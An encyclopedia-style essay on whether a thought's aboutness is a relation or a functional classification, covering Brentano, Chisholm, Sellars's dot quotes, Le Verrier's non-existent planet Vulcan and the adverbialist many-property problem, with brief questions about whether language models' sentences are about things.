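# Whether a thought's aboutness is a relation or a functional classification, and what follows for AI systems

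## What the dispute over aboutness is

Intentionality is the feature of a thought by which it is about something, such as Venice, the number seven, or a friend's bad mood. Philosophers have disagreed since the late nineteenth century over what sort of fact this is. On the relational analysis, "is about" names a relation between a thinker or a thought and something else. On the functional classification view, to say what a thought is about is to classify it by the job it does. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars (1912–1989) gave the second view its fullest form. The dispute began over human minds, but it now also bears on machines, since they produce sentences about things like Venice too.

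### One report, two readings

The sentence "Ann thinks that Venice is sinking" reports a mental act, which in this literature means a particular occurrence of thinking, judging or perceiving, whether or not it is deliberate. If Ann has the thought at breakfast and again at noon, those are two mental acts. The that-clause, "that Venice is sinking", gives what Ann thinks, which is a proposition. A proposition is true or false, and other people can think it too and express it in other languages. A state of affairs, by contrast, is a way things could be, such as Venice's sinking, and it either obtains or fails to obtain. If the city stood on firm rock, the state of affairs would not obtain and the proposition would be false, but Ann could still think that Venice is sinking.

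Bergmann (1955), in *Intentionality*, held that we can always rephrase a statement like "Ann sees the tree" with a that-clause, so that a whole sentence gives the content: "Ann sees that this is a tree." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilfrid Sellars* uses that-clauses to distinguish thoughts, such as beliefs, hopes and wishes, from the rest of mental life, such as a sensation of warmth, which doesn't take one.

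On the relational reading, "thinks" expresses a relation, roughly as "lives near" does in "Ann lives near Venice". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* applies this reading to "Ava believes that Lionel Jospin is a Socialist". What Ava believes is essentially about Jospin and the property of being a Socialist, so in believing it she stands in a relation to both, even if she has never seen him. This creates a tension, because Ava's belief is a state inside her, yet its identity seems to depend on a man who may be far away.

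Relational theorists disagree about what a thought is related to. If Ann believes that Venice is sinking, her belief might relate her to a proposition, to a state of affairs, or to Venice together with the property of sinking. In *The Primacy of the Intentional*, the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm (1984) instead took the most basic kind of belief to relate a believer to a property she attributes to herself. On his account, Ann can believe of Venice that it is sinking only if she bears some relation to Venice and to nothing else. Suppose Venice is the one city she is now reading about. She then attributes to herself the property of reading about exactly one city, which is sinking. Her belief is about Venice only indirectly, as whatever city she is reading about.

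On the functional reading, which Sellars (1974), in *Meaning as functional classification*, defended, the that-clause does not name anything for Ann to stand in a relation to. It classifies her mental act. A carved piece of wood and a shape on a screen can both be bishops, because both move diagonally and capture as bishops do, and no one wonders what relation the wood bears to some further thing called Bishop. In a similar way, Ann's act is a thought that Venice is sinking because it does in her thinking what the sentence "Venice is sinking" does in our talk. The sight of water in a square may prompt it. It leads her to other thoughts, for instance that some Italian city is sinking. It also affects what she does, such as whether she buys a ground-floor flat there. (Sellars invented a special kind of quotation mark, the dot quote, for sorting words by their jobs across languages.)

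On this reading, Ann can still be related to Venice in many ways. She may have visited the city, and light from its buildings may have reached her eyes, and these facts may help to explain how her thought came to do its job. Sellars denied that when we report her thought we *say* that she stands in a relation to a proposition, or to anything else the that-clause might name. He also denied that talk of thoughts is shorthand for talk of behaviour. In *Meaning and Intentionality*, Tsuchiya finds that Chisholm rejected that idea too, but disagreed with Sellars about the order of explanation. Chisholm explained the meaning of words through the intentionality of thoughts, while Sellars held that one can analyse a statement of what a word means without appealing to thoughts.

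One can also reject the relation without accepting the functional reading, as Bergmann did. When someone sees a red spot, he argued, there is the fact that the spot is red, the fact that the awareness is a perceiving, and the fact that the awareness is *of* the spot's being red. He took this "of" to attribute a nonrelational character to the awareness, not a relation between two things or what he called a pseudorelation, which joins a thing to whatever a sentence refers to. He called that character a "proposition", which is unfortunate because most philosophers use the word for something shareable that is true or false.

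### Brentano's question

The modern debate starts from Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1874 that every mental phenomenon "includes something as object within itself". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds three claims in the passage. The first is that mental states are directed at things other than themselves. The second is that those things have what Brentano called intentional inexistence, which may mean that they exist in the mind, that they need not exist at all, or both. The third, which is what philosophers usually mean by "Brentano's thesis", is that all and only mental states have this directedness.

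Brentano also asked whether the directedness is a relation, and his own answer wavered. If one thing is larger than another, both things exist. In an appendix of 1911 he observed that with thinking only the thinker has to exist, and he suggested that we might better call the whole business "quasi-relational". So the relational analysis cannot simply claim him as its founder. (Objects that do not exist get a case to themselves, about a planet.)

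Chisholm (1952), in *Intentionality and the Theory of Signs*, restated Brentano's thesis as a claim about language. Diogenes can look for an honest man even if there are none, but he cannot sit in his tub unless there is a tub. By Chisholm's working test, a simple statement is intentional if it uses a noun phrase without implying either that there is, or that there is not, anything to which the phrase applies. The thesis is then that we cannot restate reports of beliefs, desires and the like in familiar words that are not intentional by this test. A psychologist could invent a term and write that the dog has an "F-expectancy", but could probably explain it only in intentional terms, by saying that the dog expects food.

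Chisholm argues by trying to do without such words and failing. Jones takes something he hears as a sign that his aunt is waiting at the railway station. Suppose we say only that what he hears puts him in a state in which he would be surprised if she were not there. He won't be surprised if he never goes to the station, so we add that he goes. He may go without thinking of his aunt, so we add that he looks for her. He may meet her and take her for someone else, so we add that he recognises her. He may also believe that he is in the bus terminal, so we must add something about his beliefs. Each repair brings back a word of the kind we were trying to avoid. Chisholm granted that a dog's response to a dinner bell might escape the difficulty, and he claimed only that "the presumption lies with the thesis of Brentano".

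That modest claim seems right for the theories he was considering, which tie a sign to a stimulus and a reaction. It has less force against an account that includes Jones's other beliefs as further states, each with its own function. But such an account must still describe those functions without using intentional words.

### Venice and the Queen of the Adriatic

"The Queen of the Adriatic" is an old name for Venice. If Ann lives near Venice, she lives near the Queen of the Adriatic, whether or not she has heard the name. But suppose she believes the name belongs to Trieste. Then she can think that Venice is sinking without thinking that the Queen of the Adriatic is sinking, even though they are the same city. Philosophers call this the failure of substitution. The usual example, from the German logician Gottlob Frege, uses "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus", two names for the planet Venus.

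Ann can accept a sentence about Venice but not the same sentence with another name for the city, which is a problem for the simplest relational reading. If thinking relates Ann to the city itself, it should not matter what anyone calls the city, just as it does not matter what a person is called when somebody kicks them. Frege answered that Ann is related to a proposition that does not contain the city. He held that a name inside a that-clause stands for its sense, a way of presenting the thing. The two names present Venice in two ways, so there are two propositions, and Ann can think one without thinking the other. Later theorists of direct reference put the city back into the proposition, partly because people can talk about a thing by name when they know no description that picks it out. These theorists then need some other explanation of why Ann can accept one sentence and not the other.

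On the functional reading, the explanation is that the two sentences do different jobs in Ann's thinking. One leads her to cancel a hotel in Venice, and the other would make her worry about Trieste. But a Venetian engineer draws many more conclusions from "Venice is sinking" than Ann does, and if every difference of job made for a different thought, the two of them could never think the same thing. A defender of the reading has to say which differences make for a different thought.

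Substitution also fails in sentences that have nothing to do with minds. It is a necessary truth that Cicero is Cicero, but not that Cicero is the orator who denounced Catiline, because he might have kept quiet. Logicians call such sentences intensional, with an s. The word describes how sentences behave, whereas intentionality, with a t, is a property of thoughts. *Intencionalidad y filosofía analítica. Brentano (y la fenomenología) vs Chisholm* criticises Chisholm's identification of the two as "misleading and purely homophonic". As Chisholm admitted, his 1952 test is also passed by some sentences that aren't about thoughts, such as "This lizard is smaller than a dragon". The failure of substitution is therefore good evidence about the sentences in which we report thoughts, but it does not show that thoughts are a special sort of thing.

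### Intending, functionalism and identity theory

Philosophers in Brentano's tradition say that a mental act *intends* its content. In this technical sense, Ann's thought intends Venice's sinking, though she neither plans nor wants the city to sink. The word goes back to the Latin *tendere*, and the image behind it is of a mind aimed at things as a bow is aimed at a target. Everyday intentions are just one of many kinds of mental state that have intentionality, along with beliefs, fears and loves. The two senses are easy to confuse when discussing software. Someone who claims that a state inside a program is about a certain file is not thereby claiming that the program wants anything done to the file.

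Functionalism is the view that a state is a belief or a pain because of its functional role, meaning what causes it, which other states it leads to and what behaviour it produces. On this view, a state made of different material would be the same kind of mental state if it played the same role.

Identity theory is the view that mental states are physical states, which in humans are brain states. On this view, Ann's thought about Venice is an event in her brain, much as lightning is an electrical discharge.

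Both are views about what mental states are, whereas Sellars's classification is primarily a view about what we say when we report them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls his theory of thinking "proto-functionalist", and it is closely related to functionalism. Still, someone could agree with Sellars about the report and also hold, with the identity theorist, that an event in Ann's brain plays the relevant role.

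### What a report says, what makes it true, and what counts as evidence

A doctor who says that Tom has measles is saying that he has a certain disease. A viral infection makes the statement true, and the evidence may be a rash. Nobody confuses the rash with the virus, but similar confusions are common with thoughts. Much of the argument about aboutness becomes clearer if we ask separately what someone says in attributing a thought, what makes the attribution true, and what evidence supports it.

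Both readings of Ann's sentence are answers about what it means, but there are more radical views. According to Robert Brandom (2026), Sellars held that to call something a believing is to place it among reasons, as something that can support other claims and be supported by them, rather than to describe it. Gauker (2026) doubts that we need an analysis of the concept of meaning. He thinks we need at most an account of what talk of meaning does in conversation. If he is right, both readings start from the wrong question.

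Even if we settled what the report says, we would still have to ask what in Ann, or around her, makes it true. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam raised this question with his story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a different chemical compound. People there say "water" exactly when we would and draw the same conclusions from it, yet Putnam argued that they are talking about a different liquid. Matsui (2020), in *Inferentialism and Semantic Externalism*, points out that Putnam had already presented this case in 1973, in a conference comment on Sellars's paper about functional classification. The objection has force if a word's job lies wholly inside the speaker, but less if that job includes dealings with the actual liquid in the rivers.

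We learn what Ann thinks from what she says and does. Sellars told a story about a man named Jones, whose neighbours can speak but have no words for inner states. Jones notices that they act intelligently even when silent, and he explains this by supposing that something like speech, which he calls thinking, goes on inside them. Their behaviour is his evidence for these thoughts, but Sellars rejected the behaviourist view that the thoughts are just the behaviour or a disposition to it.

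### Machines, and the cases to come

A language model is a program that has learnt from a very large body of text how to continue a text. When it produces "Venice is sinking", the written evidence can look much as it does with Ann. If a thought's aboutness is a relation, we have to ask what could put the machine, or some state in it, into that relation to Venice or to a proposition. If Chisholm was right that words get their reference from thoughts, the machine's sentences might be about Venice only because people use and interpret them. If an attribution of thought is a functional classification, we have to ask whether anything in the machine does enough of the right job, and how much is enough when the machine has never seen a canal. On either reading, we need more facts about the machine to settle the matter.

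Nine cases follow, five from the philosophical debate and four about machines.

| Case | What it tests |
|---|---|
| A thought about a planet that does not exist | Whether a relation can hold when one of its ends is missing |
| The German word "und" | Whether a statement of meaning relates a word to something or sorts it by its job |
| Thought and speech | Which of the two explains the aboutness of the other |
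| A human brain, a Martian and a computer | Whether different physical states can be the same thought |
| A red cube in plain view | Whether functional classification leaves out direct contact with the object |
| Searle's Chinese room and Block's lookup machine | Whether the right answers, or the right program, are enough for understanding |
| A language model trained only on text | How much of a word's job survives without perception and action |
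| A software agent that states a plan and carries it out | Whether adding action changes what we may attribute |
| An internal state of a language model that researchers label as a thought | What would justify the label |

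## A thought about a planet that does not exist

In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used small irregularities in the motion of Uranus to predict the position of an unknown planet. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within about a degree of that position. In 1859 he tried the same method on Mercury, whose orbit itself rotates slightly faster than Newton's theory could explain. He proposed that a planet or a swarm of smaller bodies inside Mercury's orbit was pulling on it. That December Edmond Lescarbault, a country doctor and amateur astronomer, wrote to him that he had seen a small black spot cross the Sun in March. Le Verrier visited and questioned him, and became convinced that the spot was a planet. The supposed planet was soon named Vulcan, and Le Verrier believed in it until he died in 1877. Vulcan does not exist. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's motion with his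 general theory of relativity, without any extra planet.

### Three claims that cannot all be true

Le Verrier's belief makes trouble for the relational analysis because three plausible claims about it conflict:

- Le Verrier thought about Vulcan.
- Thinking about something is a relation to it.
- A relation holds only if both its terms exist.

Kriegel (2007), in *Intentional Inexistence and Phenomenal Intentionality*, gives the puzzle in this three-part form, with Bigfoot in place of Vulcan. He takes the relational claim in a strong sense, on which the relation gives the thought its aboutness. He supports the claim that relations need existing terms with ordinary cases. For example, you can kick a parrot only if there is a parrot.

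Someone might deny that Le Verrier thought about Vulcan. Perhaps a name without a bearer gives us nothing to think, and he only seemed to himself to be having a thought. Kriegel replies that the same puzzle arises for the seeming, because Le Verrier seemed to be thinking of Vulcan in particular, and we can ask how that related him to Vulcan. Bourget and Mendelovici (2023), in *Is Intentionality a Relation?*, a dialogue among defenders of three views, add a second objection. If thoughts about non-existent things have no content, then a thought about Santa Claus does not differ in content from a thought about Pegasus. Yet Le Verrier's belief in Vulcan led him to a village doctor's house to inspect a telescope, which a belief in Pegasus would not have done.

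A subtler proposal is that thinking about an object is a relation to it when the object exists and something else when it doesn't. Le Verrier's own career makes this hard to accept. In the summer of 1846 he calculated that an unseen planet would explain a discrepancy, and in 1859 he did the same again. Nothing he could have noticed in his own mind would have told him that only the first planet existed. In the dialogue, the character Abstractus argues more generally that the two kinds of thought feel alike and play the same part in inference and action, so it is ad hoc to give them different natures.

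That isn't a proof, because a forged banknote can feel just like a real one. But anyone who gives this reply still has to explain the Vulcan thought without appealing to a relation to Vulcan. Once we have that explanation, we can reasonably ask why it wouldn't also work for the Neptune thought.

### Everything Le Verrier believes

A good argument for the relational analysis rests on a valid inference. If Lescarbault believes everything Le Verrier believes, and Le Verrier believes that Vulcan orbits inside Mercury's path, then Lescarbault believes that Vulcan orbits inside Mercury's path.

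The inference is plainly valid, and it seems to have the same form as an inference about ownership. If Lescarbault owns everything Le Verrier owns, and Le Verrier owns a certain telescope, then Lescarbault owns that telescope. In both inferences, the first premise amounts to "for every x, if Le Verrier stands in this relation to x, then Lescarbault does too", and the second premise supplies an x. For the belief inference to have this form, "that Vulcan orbits inside Mercury's path" must name something, and "believes" must express a relation to it. If we treated "believes-that-Vulcan-orbits-inside-Mercury's-path" as a single verb with no separate parts, the two premises would have nothing in common and the conclusion would not follow.

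We can also say that what Le Verrier believed was false, that Lescarbault believed it too, and that other astronomers doubted it. In all three remarks we seem to be talking about the same thing, a proposition.

Still, the argument supports a different relation from the one in the puzzle. The two men share something they both believe, and nobody *believes* a planet in that sense. If the argument succeeds, Le Verrier stood in a relation to a proposition, but we still have to explain how he was thinking about Vulcan.

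### What might stand at the other end

The boldest repair allows a relation to hold even when one of the things it relates does not exist. The Austrian philosopher Alexius Meinong held that an object can have properties whether or not it exists. On his view, Vulcan can be a planet, and can be what Le Verrier was thinking about, without existing. This has the merit of treating Vulcan and Neptune alike. Kriegel objects that it makes aboutness the only relation that does not require the things it relates to exist. A follower of Meinong can answer that some non-mental relations do not require this either, since Vulcan was smaller than Neptune.

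Kriegel reads such comparisons as conditionals, meaning that if there were such a planet, it would be smaller than Neptune. He points out that we can't rewrite reports of thinking in the same way, because Le Verrier actually was thinking of Vulcan. But the conditional reading appeals mainly to people who already believe that relations hold only between things that exist, so this exchange does little to settle the dispute.

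A more serious difficulty is explaining what would make the relation hold. Neptune affected Le Verrier's data by pulling on Uranus, but Vulcan had no effect on anything. His calculations also left Vulcan's mass open, because a lighter planet close to Mercury would disturb Mercury as much as a heavier one close to the Sun. If there are non-existent planets, presumably many fit his description, and it is hard to see what could have connected his thought to one in particular. Kriegel raises a related problem for the suggestion that Vulcan is a real planet in some other possible world. He takes causal contact with a thing to be a precondition of representing it, and things in different worlds cannot affect each other. That principle is awkward for Kriegel himself, since nobody has had causal contact with Bigfoot either.

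A better candidate for the thought's object might be a state of affairs that does not obtain, such as Venice's sinking if the city stood on rock. Venice's sinking would still have all its parts, since Venice exists and some things sink, but Vulcan's orbiting inside Mercury's path lacks a part because Vulcan does not exist. We could avoid this problem by using only general properties, as in "there being exactly one planet inside Mercury's path", but then it is unclear what sort of thing this state of affairs is when it doesn't obtain. It can't be a concrete fact in the solar system because, as Abstractus remarks in the dialogue, there are no concrete facts that do not obtain. If it is abstract, it is hard to distinguish from a proposition.

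From about 1910, Bertrand Russell tried for some years to do without false objects of any kind. In his example, Othello believes that Desdemona loves Cassio. Desdemona's love for Cassio does not exist, but Desdemona, the relation of loving, and Cassio do. Russell's multiple-relation theory proposed that believing relates Othello to all three of these terms at once, and that the belief is true if Desdemona does love Cassio. The theory explains how a belief about existing things can be false, but on its own it cannot explain a belief about Vulcan, because Vulcan would have to be one of the terms. Russell therefore needed the further idea that an ordinary name is short for a description. Le Verrier would then believe that exactly one planet is disturbing Mercury, and that it orbits inside Mercury's path. The terms of this belief are Mercury and various properties and relations, all of which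 exist.

The theory has other problems. Believing that Mercury orbits inside Venus's path is different from believing that Venus orbits inside Mercury's, but the two beliefs have the same terms, so Russell had to add something to fix their order. In 1913 his student Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that a theory of judgement must make it impossible to judge nonsense, and that Russell's allowed beliefs whose terms don't form a sentence, such as the belief that Mercury Venuses the Sun. The theory also has to give up the argument about Lescarbault, because if a belief is a relation to several things at once, there is no single thing that both men believe, and "everything Le Verrier believes" has nothing to range over.

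If a belief is a relation to a proposition, there is again a single thing believed. Bourget and Mendelovici call this the Abstract Contents View and report that it has been dominant since Frege and Russell. The proposition that Vulcan orbits inside Mercury's path existed in 1859 whether or not the planet did, so Le Verrier's belief could relate him to it. But being related to a proposition isn't enough to make a thought about a planet. Le Verrier's thought was about Vulcan, not the proposition, presumably because the proposition was itself about Vulcan. We can then ask whether the proposition's aboutness is a relation.

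Theorists of direct reference hold that a proposition about a thing contains the thing. If so, the proposition that Vulcan is round has a gap where the planet should be. Several astronomers once reported a moon of Venus, later named Neith, which does not exist either. The proposition that Neith is round has the same gap, so the two propositions would be identical, but they are clearly different.

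The proposition may instead contain a description, which is the option Abstractus favours. On his account, your thoughts about a pop singer are about that singer because he fits the description in them well enough. Nothing fits the description in Le Verrier's thought, but we can still call it a thought about Vulcan, meaning that it contains the Vulcan description. This seems to me the most workable form of the view.

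 It comes at a price, however. Anyone who accepts it has given up the claim that thinking about Vulcan is a relation to Vulcan.

In *Intentional Relations*, Sainsbury tries to keep some of the relational picture. Thinking about Obama and thinking about Pegasus seem to be the same kind of thing, since both are thinking about something, but only the first seems to relate the thinker to anything. He concludes that all intentional states are two-term relations, whether or not the representations they involve refer to anything. If he is right, the second term in Le Verrier's case is still not a planet.

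### Prior's way of cutting the sentence

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior, in *Objects of Thought* (1971), questioned the grammar behind the argument about Lescarbault. He read "Le Verrier believes that Vulcan orbits inside Mercury's path" as a name and a whole sentence joined by "believes that", whereas we tend to see two names joined by the verb "believes". For Prior, "believes that" works like a verb on its left and, on its right, like "it is not the case that", which we put in front of a sentence to make a longer one. Nobody thinks that "It is not the case that Vulcan exists" reports a relation to a proposition. On this reading, "believes that" is not a relation word, because a relation word takes names on both sides and "that" does not turn the sentence after it into a name.

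Prior could still explain why the inference about Lescarbault is valid. He would write the first premise as "for every p, if Le Verrier believes that p, then Lescarbault believes that p". The letter p stands in for a sentence, not a name. If we replace p with "Vulcan orbits inside Mercury's path", the conclusion follows without our having named a proposition. We make similar inferences in English with other words that are not names. If Le Verrier treated his staff harshly, it follows that he treated them somehow, but "somehow" doesn't stand for an object.

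This greatly weakens the argument for propositions. Belief reports have a part that can vary while the rest stays fixed, but concluding that this part names something requires a further assumption. Many logicians make that assumption because they agree with the American philosopher W. V. Quine that "for every" always ranges over objects, and they understand "for every p" only as a way of talking about propositions. Ordinary English gives them some support, since a noun phrase can also follow the verb, as in "Lescarbault believed Le Verrier's hypothesis", and Prior has to rewrite such sentences.

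His reading also leaves two things unexplained. It covers "believes that" but not "was thinking of Vulcan", unless we can always turn the second kind of report into the first, as Bergmann claimed we could with seeing a tree. And the sentence after "believes that" still contains the name "Vulcan", so we need an account of what a name without a bearer contributes to a sentence. (Sellars's treatment of empty names and of quantification belongs with the German word "und".)

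### Thinking Vulcan-wise

Kriegel applies a similar idea to "thinking of". In "Jim walks slowly", the adverb describes how Jim walks and does not relate him to a thing called slowness. Likewise, Kriegel proposes, someone who thinks of Bigfoot is thinking "Bigfoot-wise". This is adverbialism, the view that thinking of something is a way of thinking and not a relation to the thing. On this view, Le Verrier could think Vulcan-wise even though Vulcan does not exist.

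Kriegel claims only that the new wording makes the non-relational view intelligible, not that it proves the view. His argument for the view is that it solves the puzzle. He also allows that a thinker may stand in a relation to an object that exists. In 1846 Le Verrier thought Neptune-wise and may in addition have stood in a relation to Neptune, but his thought did not get its aboutness from that relation. Adverbialism also explains how a thought can leave details unspecified. Any planet you land on either has rings or doesn't, but you can think planet-wise without thinking either ringed-planet-wise or ringless-planet-wise.

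Kriegel himself raises the obvious worry that we don't know what thinking Vulcan-wise is. Nothing in the shape of the printed word "Vulcan" could make it about a planet, and the same letters might have named a dog. He answers that conscious thoughts, unlike printed words, have phenomenal character, or what it is like to have them. He asks us to imagine a soul floating in otherwise empty space, which by luck has experiences just like yours. If it visualises a camel, he argues, its experience is about a camel, although there is nothing around for it to be related to. Kriegel admits that directedness without a relation is somewhat mystifying. He applies adverbialism only to conscious states, and holds that unconscious ones get their aboutness from their relations to conscious ones, a claim that comes up again with Searle's Chinese room.

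Angela Mendelovici defends a wider version of the non-relational view in *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018), and a character called Mentalicus defends it in the dialogue. On this Aspect View, the content of a thought is an aspect of the thought, which could be a part that can't exist without the thought, a property of it, or even the whole state. So Le Verrier's mind supplied the content of his belief, and that content didn't need to be something that exists outside him.

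Abstractus objects that Lescarbault could then never believe what Le Verrier believed, because each man would have only his own content. Mentalicus accepts that there are two contents but answers that they can be of the same type, much as two coins can share a denomination without either being a relation to it. "Lescarbault believes everything Le Verrier believes" would then mean that for each of Le Verrier's beliefs, Lescarbault has one of the same type, and the inference still works.

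### A small planet and a hot star

The best-known objection to adverbialism is the many-property problem, which Frank Jackson raised in 1977 against adverbial theories of perception. Grzankowski (2018), in *The Determinable-Determinate Relation Can't Save Adverbialism*, sets it out for thought using coloured shapes, but an astronomical example works equally well. If Le Verrier is thinking about a small planet and a hot star, while Lescarbault is thinking about a hot planet and a small star, they are clearly having different thoughts.

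An adverbialist might describe Le Verrier's act of thinking, t, with one adverb for each thing that comes into it:

small-wise(t) & planet-wise(t) & hot-wise(t) & star-wise(t)

Lescarbault's act, u, gets this description:

hot-wise(u) & planet-wise(u) & small-wise(u) & star-wise(u)

The order of statements joined by "and" does not change what they jointly claim. Both acts therefore have the same four properties, and the adverbialist has one type of thought where there should be two. The adverbialist's description leaves out that smallness goes with the planet in one thought and with the star in the other. A relational theorist can easily capture this difference by pointing to two different pairs of objects.

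The adverbialist can try to fuse the adverbs, so that Le Verrier thinks small-planet-wise and hot-star-wise, while Lescarbault thinks hot-planet-wise and small-star-wise. This separates the two thoughts, but it loses the obviously good inference from thinking about a small planet to thinking about a planet. If "small-planet-wise" is a single unstructured word, we can't infer "planet-wise" from it, just as we can't infer that something is an apple because it is a pineapple.

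Kriegel accepts the fusion and explains the inference differently. Being scarlet is a more specific way of being red, so whatever is scarlet is red, even though the word "scarlet" doesn't contain the word "red". Philosophers call red a *determinable* and scarlet one of its *determinates*. Kriegel argues that thinking small-planet-wise is likewise a determinate of thinking planet-wise, so whoever does the first also does the second.

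Grzankowski replies that anything with a determinable property must also have one of its determinates. Whatever is red is scarlet, crimson or some other particular shade. If thinking planet-wise is a determinable, anyone who thinks about a planet must also have a more specific thought, such as one about a small, hot or ringed planet. But people can think about a planet without thinking about any such detail. Grzankowski's own example is Mary, who knows that someone has left puzzle pieces on her desk and comes to believe that one of them is square, without having any thought about its colour.

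Kriegel might try counting "thinking of a planet and leaving everything else open" as one more determinate. That looks like a trick, since a red of no particular shade is not a further shade of red. It would be better to drop the comparison with colours and look for another link between the thoughts. Grzankowski considers the link between being a bachelor and being unmarried, which doesn't have the unwanted consequence, but he points out that the adverbialist would then be treating the link as a brute fact. The relational theorist can explain it by saying that every small planet is a planet, so to think of a small planet is to think of a planet.

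That explanation is less straightforward when the small planet is Vulcan. There is no object whose properties could explain how the parts of the thought fit together, so the relational theorist has to turn to non-existent objects or to the structure of a proposition. In the dialogue, Mentalicus argues that structured propositions raise the same problem again, because their defender has to explain how the parts form a whole that is more than a list. D'Ambrosio's *The Many-Property Problem is Your Problem, Too* argues that several widely accepted theories of perception also face the problem, and offers adverbialists a solution that builds the meaning of the whole from its parts. Crane and Grzankowski's *The significance of the many property problem* (2022) likewise concludes that the problem arises for all the leading theories of experience and is not by itself a good reason to reject adverbialism.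 Four years earlier, Grzankowski had written that "Adverbialism is still dead". His objection to Kriegel's particular solution still seems sound, but the many-property problem no longer looks like a reason to prefer the relational view.

### Where the argument stands

In the dialogue, the view that thinking is a relation to ordinary objects is set aside early, largely because of cases like Vulcan. The remaining dispute is over whether to explain thinking in terms of abstract propositions or aspects of the mind. Of the dialogue's two authors, Bourget favours propositions and Mendelovici favours aspects.

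Mentalicus's main complaint about propositions is that they are outside space and time, so it is hard to see how a relation to one could make Le Verrier travel and ask questions, as his belief did. Abstractus answers that abstract properties already make a difference to the world, because things are round by instantiating roundness. Representing could be a second relation like instantiating. Mentalicus doubts that instantiating is a relation at all. If it were, a thing and its roundness would have to instantiate that relation too, and so on without end. A second special relation would also be as mysterious as what it was meant to explain.

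The Aspect View also has a difficulty with truth. Le Verrier's belief was false, so it must have had a truth condition that the solar system didn't meet. It isn't obvious how an aspect of his own mind could set such a condition. Mentalicus replies that what we think with may be different from what sets the conditions for truth, and that thinkers set them by accepting, perhaps only implicitly, some standard for when the world matches their thoughts. Abstractus asks how anyone could accept a standard about the world without already being able to think about the world. Mentalicus takes this objection seriously, and suggests that we can refer directly to our own mental states and work outwards from there. He also argues that propositions face the same problem, because it is a further fact that a belief is true when its proposition obtains. Abstractus thinks this is no further fact, since for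 a proposition to be true is just for it to obtain.

In *Relational vs Adverbial Conceptions of Phenomenal Intentionality*, Bourget (2019) gives three arguments for a relational view, based on its ability to account for truth conditions, on language, and on what experience is like. He seems to have the stronger case on truth, because a proposition is at least the right sort of thing to be true or false. Mentalicus has the advantage in explaining how contents come to affect what people do. The work in which Mentalicus appears ends with the question of why "no view of intentionality seems any good". But neither of the two remaining views treats a thought about Vulcan as a relation to Vulcan.

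### Non-relational does not mean functional

Even if thinking about Vulcan isn't a relation to Vulcan, it doesn't follow that saying what Le Verrier thought is classifying his thought by its function, as Sellars held. Grzankowski lists Sellars among the adverbialists about thought, but "Vulcan-wise" means only that Le Verrier was thinking in a certain way, and philosophers who accept that description disagree about what the way consists in.

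Kriegel and Mendelovici hold that a thought's aboutness consists, at bottom, in what the thought is like for the person who has it, not in its function. Bergmann did not use function to explain the nonrelational character of an awareness either. Prior's grammar does not address what aboutness consists in. On a functional account, Le Verrier's thought was about Vulcan because it arose from the figures for Mercury and led him to expect small dark spots on the Sun and to go and question Lescarbault.

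These answers conflict in particular cases. Kriegel holds that a soul in empty space can think of a camel, though it has never perceived anything and can't act on anything. If the function of a camel thought includes responding to camels, the soul has no camel thoughts. Now imagine a being whose states function exactly as Le Verrier's belief did but are not phenomenally conscious. On the functional account, this being believes in Vulcan, but on Kriegel's it does so at most derivatively, through someone else's conscious states.

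A functional account of aboutness can include relations. If dealings with the actual planet count as part of a thought's function, then Le Verrier's thoughts about Neptune and Vulcan had different functions, however alike they seemed to him. Whether aboutness is a relation and whether it is functional are therefore separate questions, and someone who rejects the relational view because Vulcan does not exist still needs a positive reason to accept a functional one. Sellars looked for that reason in what we do when we explain the meaning of a word.

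## Saying what the German word "und" means

Sellars's *Meaning as functional classification* turns on a sentence that might come up in a first German lesson:

"Und" (in German) means and.

A statement of what "und" means seems to report a relation between the German word and a second thing, its meaning. But it is hard to say what that second thing could be. "Venice" names a city, but nobody has ever encountered an object that "und" names. If we can explain the statement without a second thing, the same explanation may also work for statements of what "red" and "Venice" mean, where it is more tempting to look for one.

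### From "means" to "are"

Sellars finds two oddities in the sentence. One is its subject. "Und" looks like the name of a single abstract item that turns up wherever somebody writes or says it. Sellars thinks this appearance has done philosophy a lot of harm. There are many particular "und"s, on pages and in conversations, and the teacher is talking about all of them:

"Und"s (in German) mean and.

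The other oddity is the last word. In "Ann is tired and hungry", the word "and" joins two adjectives, but here it joins nothing. The teacher seems to be holding the word up for inspection, so we might put it in quotation marks:

"Und" (in German) means "and".

Sellars rejects this version, because it tells us only that two words have the same meaning. You can learn from a dictionary that the Dutch "en" means the same as the Danish "og" and still have no idea what either of them means. The teacher gives the meaning of "und", and she can do so because her pupils already know how to use "and". Sellars's final version is:

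"Und"s (in German) are •and•s.

The dots are Sellars's dot quotes. An •and• is any expression, in any language, that functions as "and" does in ours, so the French "et" is an •and•, and so is "og". The word between the dots serves as a sample, like a screw that a customer holds up in a hardware shop when asking for ten of the same kind. Sellars calls a dot-quoted word an illustrating sortal. A sortal is a common noun, such as "dog" or "pawn", that sorts things into a kind and lets us count them. A dot-quoted word is an illustrating sortal because it picks out a kind by showing an example. Brandom (2014) points out in *Sellars's Metalinguistic Expressivist Nominalism* that you cannot understand a dot-quoted word unless you understand the word between the dots. With ordinary quotation marks, you can talk about "og" without knowing what it means.

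Sellars calls "means" "a specialized form of the copula" because the verb in the final version is "are". The copula is the "is" in "Rex is a dog", which puts Rex in a kind and does not seem to relate him to a second thing called Dog. On Sellars's analysis, the German teacher likewise uses "means" to put "und"s in a kind, even though the word has the same grammar as "kicks".

### What an •and• does

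The noun •and• is only as clear as the idea of functioning as "and" does. According to Sellars, a function is made up of three kinds of transition. *Entry transitions* lead from the world into language, as when someone sees a coin and says "Here is a penny". *Internal transitions* lead from some sentences to others, as from "All men are mortal" to "No non-mortals are men". *Exit transitions* lead from language to action, as when someone says "I will now raise my hand" and raises it.

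As a logical word, "und" gets its function almost entirely from internal transitions. For any two sentences P and Q, German speakers are ready to go:

- from P and Q, taken separately, to "P und Q"
- from "P und Q" to P
- from "P und Q" to Q

A word like "red" needs all three kinds of transition. People say it when they see a ripe tomato, infer from it that the tomato has a colour, and stop their cars after saying "The light is red". Many of the internal transitions depend on subject matter as well as logical form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of inferring "The street will be wet" from "It is raining". Sellars counted this as a good inference without an unspoken premise about rain and streets.

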